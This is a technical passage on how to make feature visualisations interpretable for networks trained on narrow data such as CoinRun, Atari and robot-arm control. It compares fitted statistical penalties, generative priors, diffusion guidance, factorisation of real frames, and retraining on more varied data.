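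Most of this loss comes from the last two positions, where the synthetic picture repeats a strong response that occurs only once in the real picture. The loss therefore discourages repeated patterns and broad areas of unusually high activation. When there are several references, VITAL averages their sorted values. It also adds small L2 and total variation penalties to remove remaining noise.

Reference patches can contain irrelevant objects. Grass, for example, may appear in many of the patches that activate a beak detector. To reduce the influence of such objects, VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response. Görgün and colleagues show that this removes irrelevant features from the picture for an ear detector.

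They compared VITAL with MACO, the Fourier method and DeepInversion, another method for visualising classes, on five networks trained on ImageNet. They report clearer pictures and better scores, including in a study with human participants. In their comparison, MACO and the Fourier method produced highly repetitive patterns on ResNet50 and on a large vision transformer. All the methods, including VITAL, had trouble with complex spatial arrangements. The running times were:

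| Method | Time per picture |
|---|---|
| MACO | 23–28 seconds |
| VITAL, class output | About 40 seconds |
| DeepInversion | 1–3 minutes |
| VITAL, hidden unit | 2–3 minutes |

VITAL suits narrow data better than MACO does, because its main constraint comes from reference images that the user supplies. It also acts on the inputs to later layers, where the weights left over from initialisation probably do most of their harm in a network like CoinRun's. However, it matches each channel separately, so it does not constrain which channels are active together or where. The picture also depends partly on the reference frames. If coins always appear beside walls in those frames, a wall in the picture could come from the references, though the relevance weights should reduce this. Since VITAL does not maximise the unit's activation, one should check that the finished picture activates the unit.

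### Constants from the network's own data

The fixed colour matrix $A$ that Cowsik and colleagues use builds in the colour statistics of photographs. If $A$ comes from a covariance matrix, $AA^\top$ recovers that covariance, and here it implies correlations of 0.91 between red and green, 0.91 between green and blue, and 0.79 between red and blue. The three values tend to rise and fall together, as they do in photographs. In an imaginary game where half the pixels are black, a quarter are yellow and a quarter are blue, red and green have a correlation of 1, but red and blue have a correlation of −0.33. The photographic matrix would speed up changes in brightness, even though the game's objects differ in whether they are yellow or blue.

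Estimating the constants from training inputs takes only a few steps:

1. Collect several thousand frames from different levels, scaled as the network receives them. Mask fixed overlays, such as CoinRun's velocity squares, because their edges would add to every frame's spectrum.
2. Apply the Fourier transform to each colour of each frame, take the magnitudes and average them. Averaging the complex coefficients instead would let waves with different phases cancel.
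3. Compute the 3 by 3 covariance of the pixel colours, $U\Lambda U^\top$, and use $A = U\Lambda^{1/2}$ as the colour matrix.
4. Use the average magnitudes as $r$ in MACO or as $W$ in an ordinary Fourier image, and repeat the search with the photographic constants for comparison.

In the imaginary game, red and green are always equal, so the matrix from step 3 isn't invertible. The parameterisation then acts as a constraint, because no search that uses this matrix can produce pure red. Adding a small constant to the entries of $\Lambda$ lets the search produce pure red again, but slowly.

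A penalty fitted to the data goes further than a change of path. Let $\mu$ be the mean training input and $\Sigma$ the covariance of all its values. For a linear unit with weights $w$, maximising

$$w \cdot x - \lambda\,(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

gives

$$x = \mu + \frac{\Sigma w}{2\lambda}.$$

If an input never varies in training, its row in $\Sigma$ is zero, so it stays at its training value however large its leftover weight is. An ordinary L2 penalty would leave a scaled-down copy of every leftover weight in the picture. In the earlier example of a linear unit with 12,000 silent inputs, the fitted penalty would remove all their contributions.

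Since $\Sigma$ has no inverse when some inputs never vary, the practical version searches over the principal components, $x = \mu + \sum_i s_i c_i u_i$, and penalises $\sum_i c_i^2$. $\Sigma$ is much easier to estimate for patches of 24 by 24 pixels, where it has about 3 million entries, than for whole CoinRun frames, where it has about 151 million.

The fitted penalty still allows a smooth cloud in the game's usual colours, because covariance describes only pairs of values and can't represent the outline of a coin. None of the remedies reported for the CoinRun, Atari and robot-arm networks uses a fitted spectrum or colour matrix, so those experiments don't show how much fitting them would help.

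### A microscopy example

In a recent example on narrow data, Park and colleagues trained their own encoder on their microscope images rather than taking features from a photograph classifier. For each feature, they optimised a Fourier image with weights $1/f^\alpha$, clamped the pixels to between −3.5 and 3.5, and ran Adam for 2,048 steps. They penalised the squared Fourier coefficients and the absolute pixel values, each with a coefficient of 0.0001.

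The pixel penalty, $\sum_j |x_j|$, was intended to produce dark backgrounds, but most of the network's inputs have each colour channel shifted to a mean of zero and scaled to a standard deviation of one. On that scale, zero is the channel's average brightness and black is a negative value, so the penalty pulls both dark and bright pixels towards the average. The result would still look dark where most of an image is empty and a few spots are bright. Penalising each pixel's distance from the value of black after normalisation would favour black backgrounds directly.

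Park and colleagues tried $\alpha$ at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 rather than measuring the spectrum of their images. In a 128-pixel image, these values give the longest wave between 5 and about 780 times the weight of the shortest one along an axis. With four sizes of jitter and three random starts, this makes 48 pictures per feature. They recognised cell structures in the results, including the nuclear envelope, which suggests that hand-designed constraints can work with a narrow training set, but the study does not isolate the effect of any one constraint. It would also be easy to select one of the 48 pictures that happens to resemble a cell structure, so anyone copying the method should look at all of them.

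### Choosing the strength

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the trade-off between a plausible picture and a faithful one a precise form. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of natural images. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a given level, the one closest to $p$ (by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) is

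$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}.$$

A larger $\beta$ gives stronger activation and less natural images. The most probable image under $q$ maximises $f(x) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$, so finding it is a penalised search with $R = -\log p$ and $\lambda = 1/\beta$. If $p$ is a Gaussian fitted to the training inputs, $R$ is the covariance penalty above, up to constants. For a game network, $p$ should describe game frames. According to the paper, the constraints in both MACO and VITAL can leave artefacts in the image.

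A strong constraint can also hide a real response. Wybitul and colleagues synthesise images from the internal representations of words in Gemma 3, a model that handles text and images. Another model recognised more than half of the animals synthesised from layer 1 when it had the category as a hint. But Wybitul and colleagues warn that their constraints may sometimes be "too restrictive" and miss genuine matches between words and images. They add that an unrecognisable image cannot prove that a match is absent, since the search may have failed. Similarly, a blank picture under a strong penalty does not show that a unit detects nothing.

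The practical answer is a sweep. One runs the search without a penalty, then raises $\lambda$ by a factor of about three each time until the picture becomes flat, with the same starting noise throughout. At each strength, one records $f(x)$ and $R(x)$ for the finished picture and for the real frames that activate the unit most. Comparing the full score, $f(x) - \lambda R(x)$, separates a failed search from a poor constraint:

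| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A real frame has a higher full score than the picture | The search missed a better image | Run more steps, or start from that frame |
| The picture has the higher score but is still a cloud | The penalty permits images unlike the data | Fit the penalty to the training inputs |
| A shape persists over several strengths and starts | The shape may be what the unit detects | Paste it into a frame where the unit is quiet |
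| The activation is below that on ordinary frames | The penalty outweighs the unit | Lower the strength |

MACO has no penalty strength to vary, but one can let each Fourier magnitude range within a factor $c$ of its average and raise $c$ gradually from 1. With any of these methods, it also helps to run the same settings on several other units and on an untrained copy of the network. A shape that appears in all of those pictures comes from the constraint, even if it looks like something in the game.

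## Searching only among plausible inputs

Hand-designed constraints can describe a game's colours and spectrum, but not the outline of a coin. A generative model trained on the game's frames, called a learned prior, can learn such outlines. The search then adjusts the model's internal code instead of the pixels, so it is limited to images that the model can generate. A stricter approach is to search a collection of real frames instead of synthesising images, which is equivalent to setting the penalty $R(x)$ to zero for every frame in the collection and to infinity for every other image.

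Both approaches have given recognisable pictures for game-playing networks. It is harder to tell how much of each picture comes from the network.

### A generator of game frames

The idea comes from work on photographs. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) ran activation maximisation through a generator network and reported the most realistic preferred images until then. Rupprecht and colleagues applied a learned prior to Atari after their direct search failed.

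Their generator is based on a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns a frame $s$ into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of 100 numbers. The decoder rebuilds the frame as $\hat s$ from a random draw of those numbers, called the code. The randomness matters because, according to *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), an ordinary autoencoder's space of codes is full of "holes" that produce unrealistic frames.

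Rupprecht and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 frames. They collected these by letting the trained network play, with a random action about one time in ten. The training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}_p(s) + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_a(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big),$$

with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$.

The first term compares the rebuilt frame with the original, but gives more weight to pixels that matter to the network:

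$$\mathcal{L}_p(s) = \sum_j m_j\,(\hat s_j - s_j)^2, \qquad m_j = \frac{|\nabla \pi(s)_j|}{\sum_i |\nabla \pi(s)_i|}.$$

Here $\nabla\pi(s)$ is the gradient of the network's policy with respect to the pixels, computed by guided backpropagation, a variant that passes back only positive signals. In Pong, a ball of four pixels would make up 0.06% of an 84 by 84 frame, so an ordinary autoencoder can leave it out with almost no increase in reconstruction error. If those four pixels held 10% of the total gradient, their weight would be about 176 times what it is under equal weighting.

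The second term is $\mathcal{L}_a(s) = \lVert A(s) - A(\hat s)\rVert^2$, where $A$ is the network's outputs. It penalises a reconstruction that looks right but changes those outputs. The third term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from it is a sensible starting point for a search.

Training took about four hours on one graphics card. After that, the generator and the game-playing network both stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to minimise

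$$E(\mu,\sigma) = T\big(A(\hat s)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big).$$

The gradient passes back through the network to the picture, and then through the decoder to the code. The target $T$ can be minus the value of one action, which finds frames where the network rates that action highly. To find frames where even the best action has a low value, Rupprecht and colleagues minimise a smooth version of the maximum,

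$$T^-(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}},$$

where $q$ holds the action values. For two actions with values 1 and 3 and $\beta = 2$, this gives 2.96. Other targets raise the lowest value, or widen the gap between the best and worst actions. As printed, the formulas for these two need a minus sign in a program that minimises $E$.

### Playing from reconstructions

A generator that leaves out the ball can't show whether a network responds to balls. Rupprecht and colleagues tested for such omissions by letting the network play from reconstructed frames instead of real ones. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

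| Frames the network sees | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Plain autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Saliency weighting only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, the saliency weighting recovered about half of the lost points, and matching the outputs recovered the rest. In Q*bert, the full method still lost more than half of the score. The generator there evidently leaves out or distorts something the network uses, and a search through it may not show what that is. Rupprecht and colleagues made pictures for about 50 games but report this test for only three.

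Anyone building such a generator should run the test before looking at any visualisations. For CoinRun, this would mean comparing the share of levels the network completes on reconstructed frames with the 99.5% it completes on real ones. This tests only the network's outputs. A hidden unit could respond quite differently to a reconstructed frame without changing the score, so its activations on real and reconstructed frames should be compared separately.

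### What the Atari and driving pictures revealed

In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues searched for frames in which the network gave a high value to moving up, and many of these showed little oxygen, as expected. But the searches for every other action also produced low-oxygen frames. The researchers concluded that the network had not learned to surface in time, and when they watched it play, suffocation was the main cause of death.

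How the network plays is better evidence for the conclusion than the generated pictures are. The network often suffocates, so low-oxygen frames were probably common among the 10,000 frames used to train the generator. The generator might then draw low oxygen whatever the target. Random draws with no target would show how often it does so. Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that one could have found the flaw by looking through the training frames, but argue that a handful of generated pictures is much easier to review.

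A similar case comes from a driving simulator, where a network learned to drive among pedestrians who crossed carefully. Rupprecht and colleagues searched for frames where the network predicted little future reward, and the pictures contained cars and traffic lights but no imminent collisions with people. They suspected that the network did not treat pedestrians as a danger, and it did run people over in a second environment where pedestrians looked at their phones. But if the generator learned only from the first environment, it had hardly any collisions to copy, so the lack of collisions in the pictures would be weak evidence about the network.

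The generator produces frames that differ from its training frames. Rupprecht and colleagues compared each generated frame with its closest training frame and counted a pixel as different if any colour or channel differed by more than 25%. In 73% of the generated frames, more than a fifth of the pixels differed. On average, a quarter of the pixels differed, which they consider high given the fixed layout of road, buildings and sky. In a Seaquest example, the submarine was in a familiar situation with the enemies in new places. But a blurred frame, or one shifted sideways by a few pixels, would also count as new, so the measurement doesn't show that the generated frames are possible.

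### From action values to hidden units

Rupprecht and colleagues report results only for action values and other outputs, so they don't show that a learned prior makes hidden units readable. The method can target hidden units, though, because $T$ can be any differentiable function of the network. For a unit in CoinRun's layer 2b, one would set $T$ to minus the unit's activation and make the second loss term match the activations of layer 2b as well as the outputs. Otherwise the generator might leave out a detail that the unit detects but that seldom affects the outputs.

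The closest attempt on CoinRun is the simulator from Lee Sharkey's project with Chiswick and colleagues, which generates whole sequences of play. The network under study sits inside the simulator's decoder with its weights frozen, so training adjusts only the simulated game around it. *Saliency as causality* reports that the simulated game stays roughly realistic even when the actions come from an untrained network or a program that always jumps right.

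The slides show searches for sequences with high, low, rising or falling values, for particular series of actions, and for strong or weak activation of one memory neuron. So the project targeted hidden units, but few single neurons could be interpreted. Principal components, which combine the activity of the memory neurons, were clearer.

The simulator is a possible source of error. It is a fairly small recurrent network, and its games sometimes continue after the player reaches the coin. It also uses only the most probable action at each step. CaveFlyer, another Procgen game, looked too complicated for a simulator of that size. A network without memory, like the one from 2020, needs only single frames, which are much easier to generate.

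### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model, the usual modern image generator, starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. EnergyDPS, the method that *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced in May 2026, steers these steps towards images that activate a chosen unit. At step $i$, the diffusion model predicts a clean image $\hat x_0$ from the current noisy image $x_i$. The method then computes the unit's activation $s(\hat x_0)$ and adds its gradient to the ordinary denoising step $x'_{i-1}$:

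$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat x_0),$$

where $\zeta_i$ is a step size and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. Unlike a search for the single best image, this gives a different sample on each run. The method also switches the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a set cap, which helps to prevent the extreme activations that a pixel search seeks out.

The experiments targeted 100 learned features from one layer of DINOv3, a large vision network, and used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Four people who didn't know which method had been used rated sets of four pictures from 1 to 4 for how clearly they shared a concept. All four raters gave EnergyDPS a higher average than MACO, the method with fixed Fourier magnitudes, but the size of the difference varied widely. One rater's averages were 2.90 for EnergyDPS and 2.77 for MACO, while another's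 were 3.57 and 1.02.

A better generator evidently doesn't make every unit readable. When GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS pictures on the same scale, 74% of learned features scored above the threshold for success, compared with 28% of single neurons.

A user with a game network needs to know whether the method requires a generator trained on a broad range of images. When the researchers replaced the ImageNet generator with one trained only on 70,000 faces, an automatic image-quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, still above MACO's 0.42. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. But the network they were visualising, DINOv3, handles all kinds of photographs, so the face generator was narrower than the network's data. For a CoinRun network, a generator trained on game frames would match the data, while one trained on photographs would lead the search to images unlike those the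 network was trained on.

Earlier work on photographs found that a broad prior can work for networks it wasn't built for. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) reports that an ImageNet prior also worked for networks trained on other datasets, including a scene classifier. The 2016 generator worked less well on networks with a different architecture. None of these studies tested a network trained on a game's drawings.

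The evidence therefore favours a generator that matches the network's inputs. Training a diffusion model on CoinRun frames should be feasible, because the game can produce as many frames as needed, but no published work appears to have used one with EnergyDPS. Even with such a model, leftover weights would still affect the gradient at every step, and with a large $\beta$ they could push the image further from the data than the denoising can correct.

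### Sorting real frames by feature

On CoinRun, the procedure that worked uses no synthesis at all. The team took these steps:

1. Let the trained network play and save a few thousand frames, well apart in time, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.
2. Pass the frames through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Arrange the activations in a matrix $A$ with one row for every position in every frame and one column for every channel.
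4. Factorise the matrix into a small number of features.
5. For each feature, find the frames and positions where it is strongest, limit how many come from the same position, and show the surrounding patches.

The fourth step uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

$$A \approx WH.$$

Each row of $H$ is a feature, a direction in activation space, and each row of $W$ gives the strengths of the features at one position. Suppose a layer has three channels, and three positions have the activations (0, 4, 1), (0, 2, 0.5) and (3, 0, 0). Two features are enough to reproduce them: (0, 1, 0.25), with strengths 4, 2 and 0 at the three positions, and (1, 0, 0), with strengths 0, 0 and 3. The second and third channels always rise together here, so the factorisation merges them into one feature. The method suits layers that end in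 ReLU, because their activations are never negative. Features can't cancel one another, because they can only add up.

For layer 2b, the team factorised the 32 channels into 16 features and labelled them by hand from the patches. Some labels are specific, such as "coin", "step" and "left edge of box". Others cover either of two things, such as a saw or a platform, and one ends in a question mark.

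The team found a variant that works better when one wants only a few features. It factorises attributions to the value function $F$ instead of activations, so a feature has to influence the output as well as respond. For the activations $a$ of one frame, they approximated the attribution as

$$a \odot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \nabla F\!\left(\tfrac{k}{10}\,a\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This averages the gradient while the activations grow from a tenth of their strength to full strength. Since attributions can be negative, the team put the positive and negative parts in separate rows before factorising. With only four features, this picked out saws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or enemies moving right. It worked less well on unusual frames, where a large part of the attribution could fall outside all the features.

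The number of frames limits what the method can find. If an object appears in one frame in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 frames contains three on average, and about 5% of such samples contain none. Searching more frames adds little time. In the EnergyDPS comparison, searching all of ImageNet took 4,252 seconds per feature on a high-end graphics card, against 96 seconds for one EnergyDPS image. At the speed of the ImageNet search, 3,000 frames would take about ten seconds, and one pass covers every unit in the network.

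### One position at a time

The player and the velocity squares always appear in the same places in a CoinRun frame, so a feature can detect one thing in the top left corner and something unrelated elsewhere. A list of the patches that activate the feature most strongly may then show only one of the two.

To deal with this, the team built a composite picture one grid position at a time. For each position, they chose the frame in which the feature was strongest there and copied in its patch, limiting how often the same frame could appear. They made the picture transparent where the response was weak.

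The composite for the coin feature shows coins across the right half and little in the left half, where coins never appear. It also shows white squares in the top left corner, which mean the player is moving right at full speed. So the "coin" feature also responds to the player's speed. This version is worth using whenever the camera is fixed or the game has a score or status display.

### How much comes from the generator

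A generator of game frames produces something like a game frame regardless of what the unit responds to. Rupprecht and colleagues obtained reasonable images for Montezuma's Revenge even though their network never learned to play that game meaningfully. They mention this as a strength, but it also shows that a convincing picture needn't reflect anything the network has learned.

EnergyDPS shows more directly that very different pictures can activate a feature about equally. The researchers added a second form of guidance that pulled the image towards a written description of a shark. As the pull grew stronger, the subject of the picture changed greatly, but they kept the activation of the chosen feature at roughly 16 to 18. They did this to warn against mixing outside goals into a visualisation. When no outside goal is added, which of the possible pictures appears depends largely on the generator.

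For narrow data, the main drawback of a generator is that it can hide a shortcut. If a saw unit responds to four pixels, a generator whose training images contain those pixels only as part of saws will draw the whole saw. The picture correctly shows what activates the unit in the game, but makes the feature look much richer than it is. The EnergyDPS paper acknowledges that a prior of natural images can similarly miss unnatural patterns that the model relies on.

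Two controls can measure how much the generator contributes. One is to draw random samples from it with no target, and the other, as with penalties, is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. For Rupprecht's generator, the second control needs a version trained with equal pixel weights and no output-matching term, because the usual loss already contains information from the trained network. An object that appears in the real search but seldom in either control is more likely to come from the unit.

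### Causes and companions

Real frames contain no invented structure, but they keep correlated objects such as coins and walls together. The CoinRun team give this as a reason to distrust heavily constrained visualisations. For example, every patch shown for their "saw or platform" feature contains a saw, but the feature is often active on platforms with no saw nearby. An object can appear in all the strongest examples even if it adds only a little to the response.

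It helps to look at images that activate a feature weakly as well as those that activate it strongly. For one DINOv3 feature, EnergyDPS images with low activation showed green courts and painted lines, often without a ball. Those with high activation all showed a tennis ball, in more varied surroundings. The high-activation images alone would suggest that the feature detects balls. One can also sample real frames from several ranges of activation.

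A simulator offers a stronger remedy because it can generate scenes that separate objects which normally occur together. Other researchers later moved CoinRun's coin away from the end of the level, and the agent mostly ran to the far wall regardless of where the coin was. When they factorised activations from the modified levels, no feature corresponded to coins alone, and several mixed coins with saws or coloured ground. The modified game also lacked the velocity squares, so the coin's position may not account for the whole change.

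A generator trained on ordinary levels learns the link between coins and walls, so a search through its outputs tends to produce images containing both. But the generator can be trained on different frames from the network under study, without changing that network. Training the generator on levels with coins in many places allows the search to produce a coin with or without a wall.

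## Retraining on more varied data

Retraining changes the network itself, whereas a generator only limits which pictures the search can produce. A network trained on more kinds of pattern should have fewer weights left at their random initial values, and shortcuts should help it less. But any clearer pictures then describe the retrained network, so this remedy is much less useful to someone who has to explain a network already in use than to someone who can still choose how to train one.

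### The diversity hypothesis

The CoinRun team's diversity hypothesis is that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data are varied enough at that level. The levels range from small patterns of pixels, through objects such as coins and saws, to the rules of the game.

They argue for "only if" on the grounds that people can make sense of a feature only when it is fairly general, like a detector that finds coins in any surroundings. On narrow data a network can do just as well by memorising, so training need not favour general features. They hold the "if" direction more loosely. Varied data alone can't guarantee a general feature, because the feature must also be relevant to the task. They still expect the rule to hold very often, because a lack of diversity is usually what limits how well a network generalises.

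CoinRun randomises the layout of each level, so the arrangement of objects varies, and the team found readable features mainly in layer 2b, which detects objects. The game has few small patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to hold mostly memorised colour combinations. Its rules are also simple, and the later layers mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher. These findings fit the hypothesis, but the hypothesis came from them, so they can't serve as a test of it.

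### From 100 levels to 100,000

As a test, the team limited the number of training levels. They trained two networks for each of seven level counts, and two researchers rated eight features of each network without being told the count. A feature scored well if it consistently responded to the same objects and if its effect on the value function made sense. Background scenery, for example, should have no effect.

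| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (average) | Features judged interpretable (average) | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so the networks trained on few levels had memorised them. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value function rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had learned how many steps remained. The network's features focused on irrelevant background objects.

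The team call these results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, for instance from a suspiciously smooth value function. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which introduces some selection bias. The ratings are noisy. One researcher scored the 100-level network at 52.5% and the other scored it at 8.75%. The overall rise in interpretability is too large for noise of this size to explain, but interpretability does not closely track generalisation. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, completion of unseen levels rose by 11 points while interpretability did not rise.

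For someone trying to fix a cloudy visualisation, the more serious limit is that the raters judged real frames and attributions, not images made by activation maximisation. The cloudy visualisations came from a network trained on an unlimited supply of levels. Adding levels does not make the pixels more varied, because new layouts reuse the same few drawings.

### New drawings and noise

The team tried to add that variety with randomly generated sprites, independent pixel noise and smoothly varying noise, but none noticeably improved the pictures.

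Noise ought to help with leftover weights. If a linear unit trains with squared error and each input value receives independent noise of variance $\tau^2$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x-y)^2+\tau^2\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The extra term shrinks every weight, including those on previously inactive inputs. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent would halve a leftover weight about every 35,000 updates. A long enough run would shrink the leftover pixel weights to near zero. If the clouds remain after that, their cause must be elsewhere, perhaps in layers 2a and 2b.

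But noise covers only a small region around each frame. A layer 2b neuron's receptive field has 576 values for each colour, so turning all the red values from 0.5 to 1 moves the patch a distance of $0.5\sqrt{576} = 12$ in a single direction. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves it 0.1 in that direction. Noise that is the same across the whole field typically moves it 2.4, which is much closer to what the search does. Because smooth noise is a better match for smooth clouds, its failure is more informative than that of independent noise.

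The team's explanation is that the network can still solve the game with shortcuts, even with new sprites and noise. They conclude that diversity may have to be judged by what the task requires. On this view, extra variety changes the features only if the network earns less reward by ignoring it.

### Robot arms in random colours

The robot-arm networks of Dai and colleagues provide the best comparison, because half of them were trained on images varied by domain randomisation, which changes a simulator's properties at random. At every time step, the simulator gave the robot, table, floor and sky new colours, textures and colour gradients, while the red target stayed the same.

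The same search, with jitter, scaling and blur, produced more edge-like, higher-contrast first-layer pictures after randomised training. In the second layer, many pictures resembled the red target surrounded by blue-green for both arms, Fetch and Jaco, although only Jaco's surroundings had a green floor. In one network, however, the second-layer filters responded to no particular pattern, and several first-layer filters looked dead, including the near-black one that turned out to matter.

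Dai and colleagues also measured the structure of the filters themselves, across 40 networks. They took the Fourier transform of each filter and scaled the power at each frequency so that the values $p_{u,v}$ add up to 1. The spectral entropy is then

$$H = -\sum_{u,v} p_{u,v}\log p_{u,v}.$$

It is high for random weights, whose power is spread over all frequencies, and low for a regular pattern such as a stripe. The table compares filters from randomised and plain training using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The statistic runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that don't overlap.

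| Measure | Layer | Statistic | p-value | Change with randomised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy | 1 | 0.251 | 5.7 × 10⁻²⁷ | Lower, so more structure |
| Spectral entropy | 2 | 0.044 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | Slightly lower |
| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 0.072 | 0.014 | Small |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2 | 0.285 | About 0 | Larger weights |

The gain in structure is clear in the first layer but tiny in the second, where the p-value is small mainly because the layer has many filters. Filters from one network also influence each other during training, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. The measure can also miss real but very local features, because a filter with one sharp spot has a flat spectrum too.

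Training on more varied data gave Fetch's pictures of the output units (the value function and policy) a wider range of colours but made them no easier to interpret.

### Why variety mattered to the arms

In these scenes a red ball is often in front of a reddish table or wall, so redness alone no longer identifies the target. Suppose the target covers the middle three pixels in a row of nine. A unit that adds up the redness of all nine pixels gives 3 for a target on black and 9 for a plain red wall. A unit with weights of 1 on the middle three pixels and −0.5 on the other six also gives 3 for the target on black, but 0 for a plain wall of any redness. Feature visualisation on the first unit makes all nine pixels red. On the second unit, it makes the middle three red and removes the red on either side.

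The second picture has a shape because neighbouring weights have opposite signs. The weights behind the CoinRun clouds seem to lack this pattern. Random backgrounds make such a pattern useful for the network to learn.

Tests with distracting objects suggest that the randomised networks learned to use more than redness. Dai and colleagues added a second object to the scene and measured how often the Jaco arm still reached the target. Some networks also received the positions and speeds of the arm's joints.

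| Jaco network | No distractor | Yellow ball | Blue ball | Red cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 99.5% | 28.1% | 72.0% | 27.4% |
| Plain training, joint readings | 99.5% | 45.1% | 91.4% | 25.8% |
| Randomised training | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.0% | 63.6% |
| Randomised training, joint readings | 99.1% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 97.0% |

The plainly trained networks mostly reached for anything with a lot of red in it. A yellow ball misled them far more than a blue one did, because yellow contains red in the RGB colours that screens use. The randomised networks hardly reacted to distractors, although their training had included none.

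The 65% has a different cause. All these tests used the simulator's plain colours, and the randomised networks without joint readings had adapted so closely to random colours that plain ones were unfamiliar. Random colours also didn't prepare the networks for other kinds of change. When the camera moved 20 centimetres, success fell to 36% even for the best Jaco network in the table.

This is evidence that variety can improve pictures, but not that it repairs the CoinRun failure. The plainly trained arms already gave some structured pictures. The arms also have only two convolutional layers, whereas the CoinRun clouds came from a third layer. They trained for at most about 20 million steps, a hundredth of CoinRun's 2 billion, so rare patterns had less time to acquire large weights. For someone planning a remedy, the most useful difference is that the random surfaces competed with the target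 for the network's main cue, which new sprites don't necessarily do.

### Small sets of photographs

Data augmentation, which randomly crops, mirrors or recolours existing training images during training, takes less work than building a new simulator. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters*, used random crops and mirroring to train networks from scratch on about 2,000 photographs of either 102 kinds of flower or 101 kinds of object. Activation maximisation produced simple textures in the early layers, then leaves, flowers and rectangles, and finally recognisable faces and motorbikes.

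A training set can be small without being narrow. Two thousand photographs of flowers contain more visual patterns than two billion frames of CoinRun. Linse and colleagues don't show how much the augmentation contributed, because they made no comparison without it and also trained the networks with a strong weight penalty. They picked the pictures by hand.

They mainly studied a network whose 3 by 3 filters are all copies of 16 fixed edge detectors, so that training learns only how to combine them. Its spatial filters can't contain leftover random patterns, which makes it an interesting candidate for narrow data. But an ordinary network trained on the same photographs also gave readable pictures, so fixed filters weren't necessary for those photographs.

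The number of classes a network must tell apart may matter more than the number of training images. Punjabi and Katsaggelos (2017), in *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training*, trained a photograph classifier on only four ImageNet classes, with 1,200 images of each. It reached 93% accuracy, but its class visualisations were crude, with green lines for a tree frog and pink shapes for a flamingo. The same architecture trained on all 1,000 classes produced frog eyes and flamingo necks. They conclude that a network develops features just complex enough for its task. Using fewer classes also makes the photographs less varied, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the task from that of the data, but the result agrees with the CoinRun team's explanation.

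Augmentation needs more care for a game-playing network than for a photograph classifier. Mirroring a photograph of a flower doesn't change its label, but mirroring a CoinRun frame changes the correct action. Recolouring is safe only if colour doesn't determine what an object does.

### Starting from broad data

Another cheap source of variety is pretraining, in which the network learns from a broad set of images before it learns the narrow task. The clearest evidence on the resulting pictures comes from art. Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020), in *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*, trained GoogLeNet to recognise the style of paintings, from a collection of 80,000, in several ways:

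- From random weights, the early layers looked much like those of a network trained on ImageNet, but pictures from the middle and late layers were much harder to interpret.
- With early layers copied from an ImageNet network and frozen, and the rest starting from random weights, readable detectors for drapery and checkerboards appeared in the middle layers.
- With all layers starting from ImageNet weights, some middle channels turned into detectors for blue mountains or house pediments. The late layers stayed hard to read.

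The network trained from random weights produced poor visualisations even though its eighty thousand paintings are hardly narrow data, which counts against a simple reading of the diversity hypothesis. Gonthier and colleagues suggest that such a large network may not need specific filters for this task. The network also classified paintings less accurately than the pretrained ones, which may partly explain its poor visualisations.

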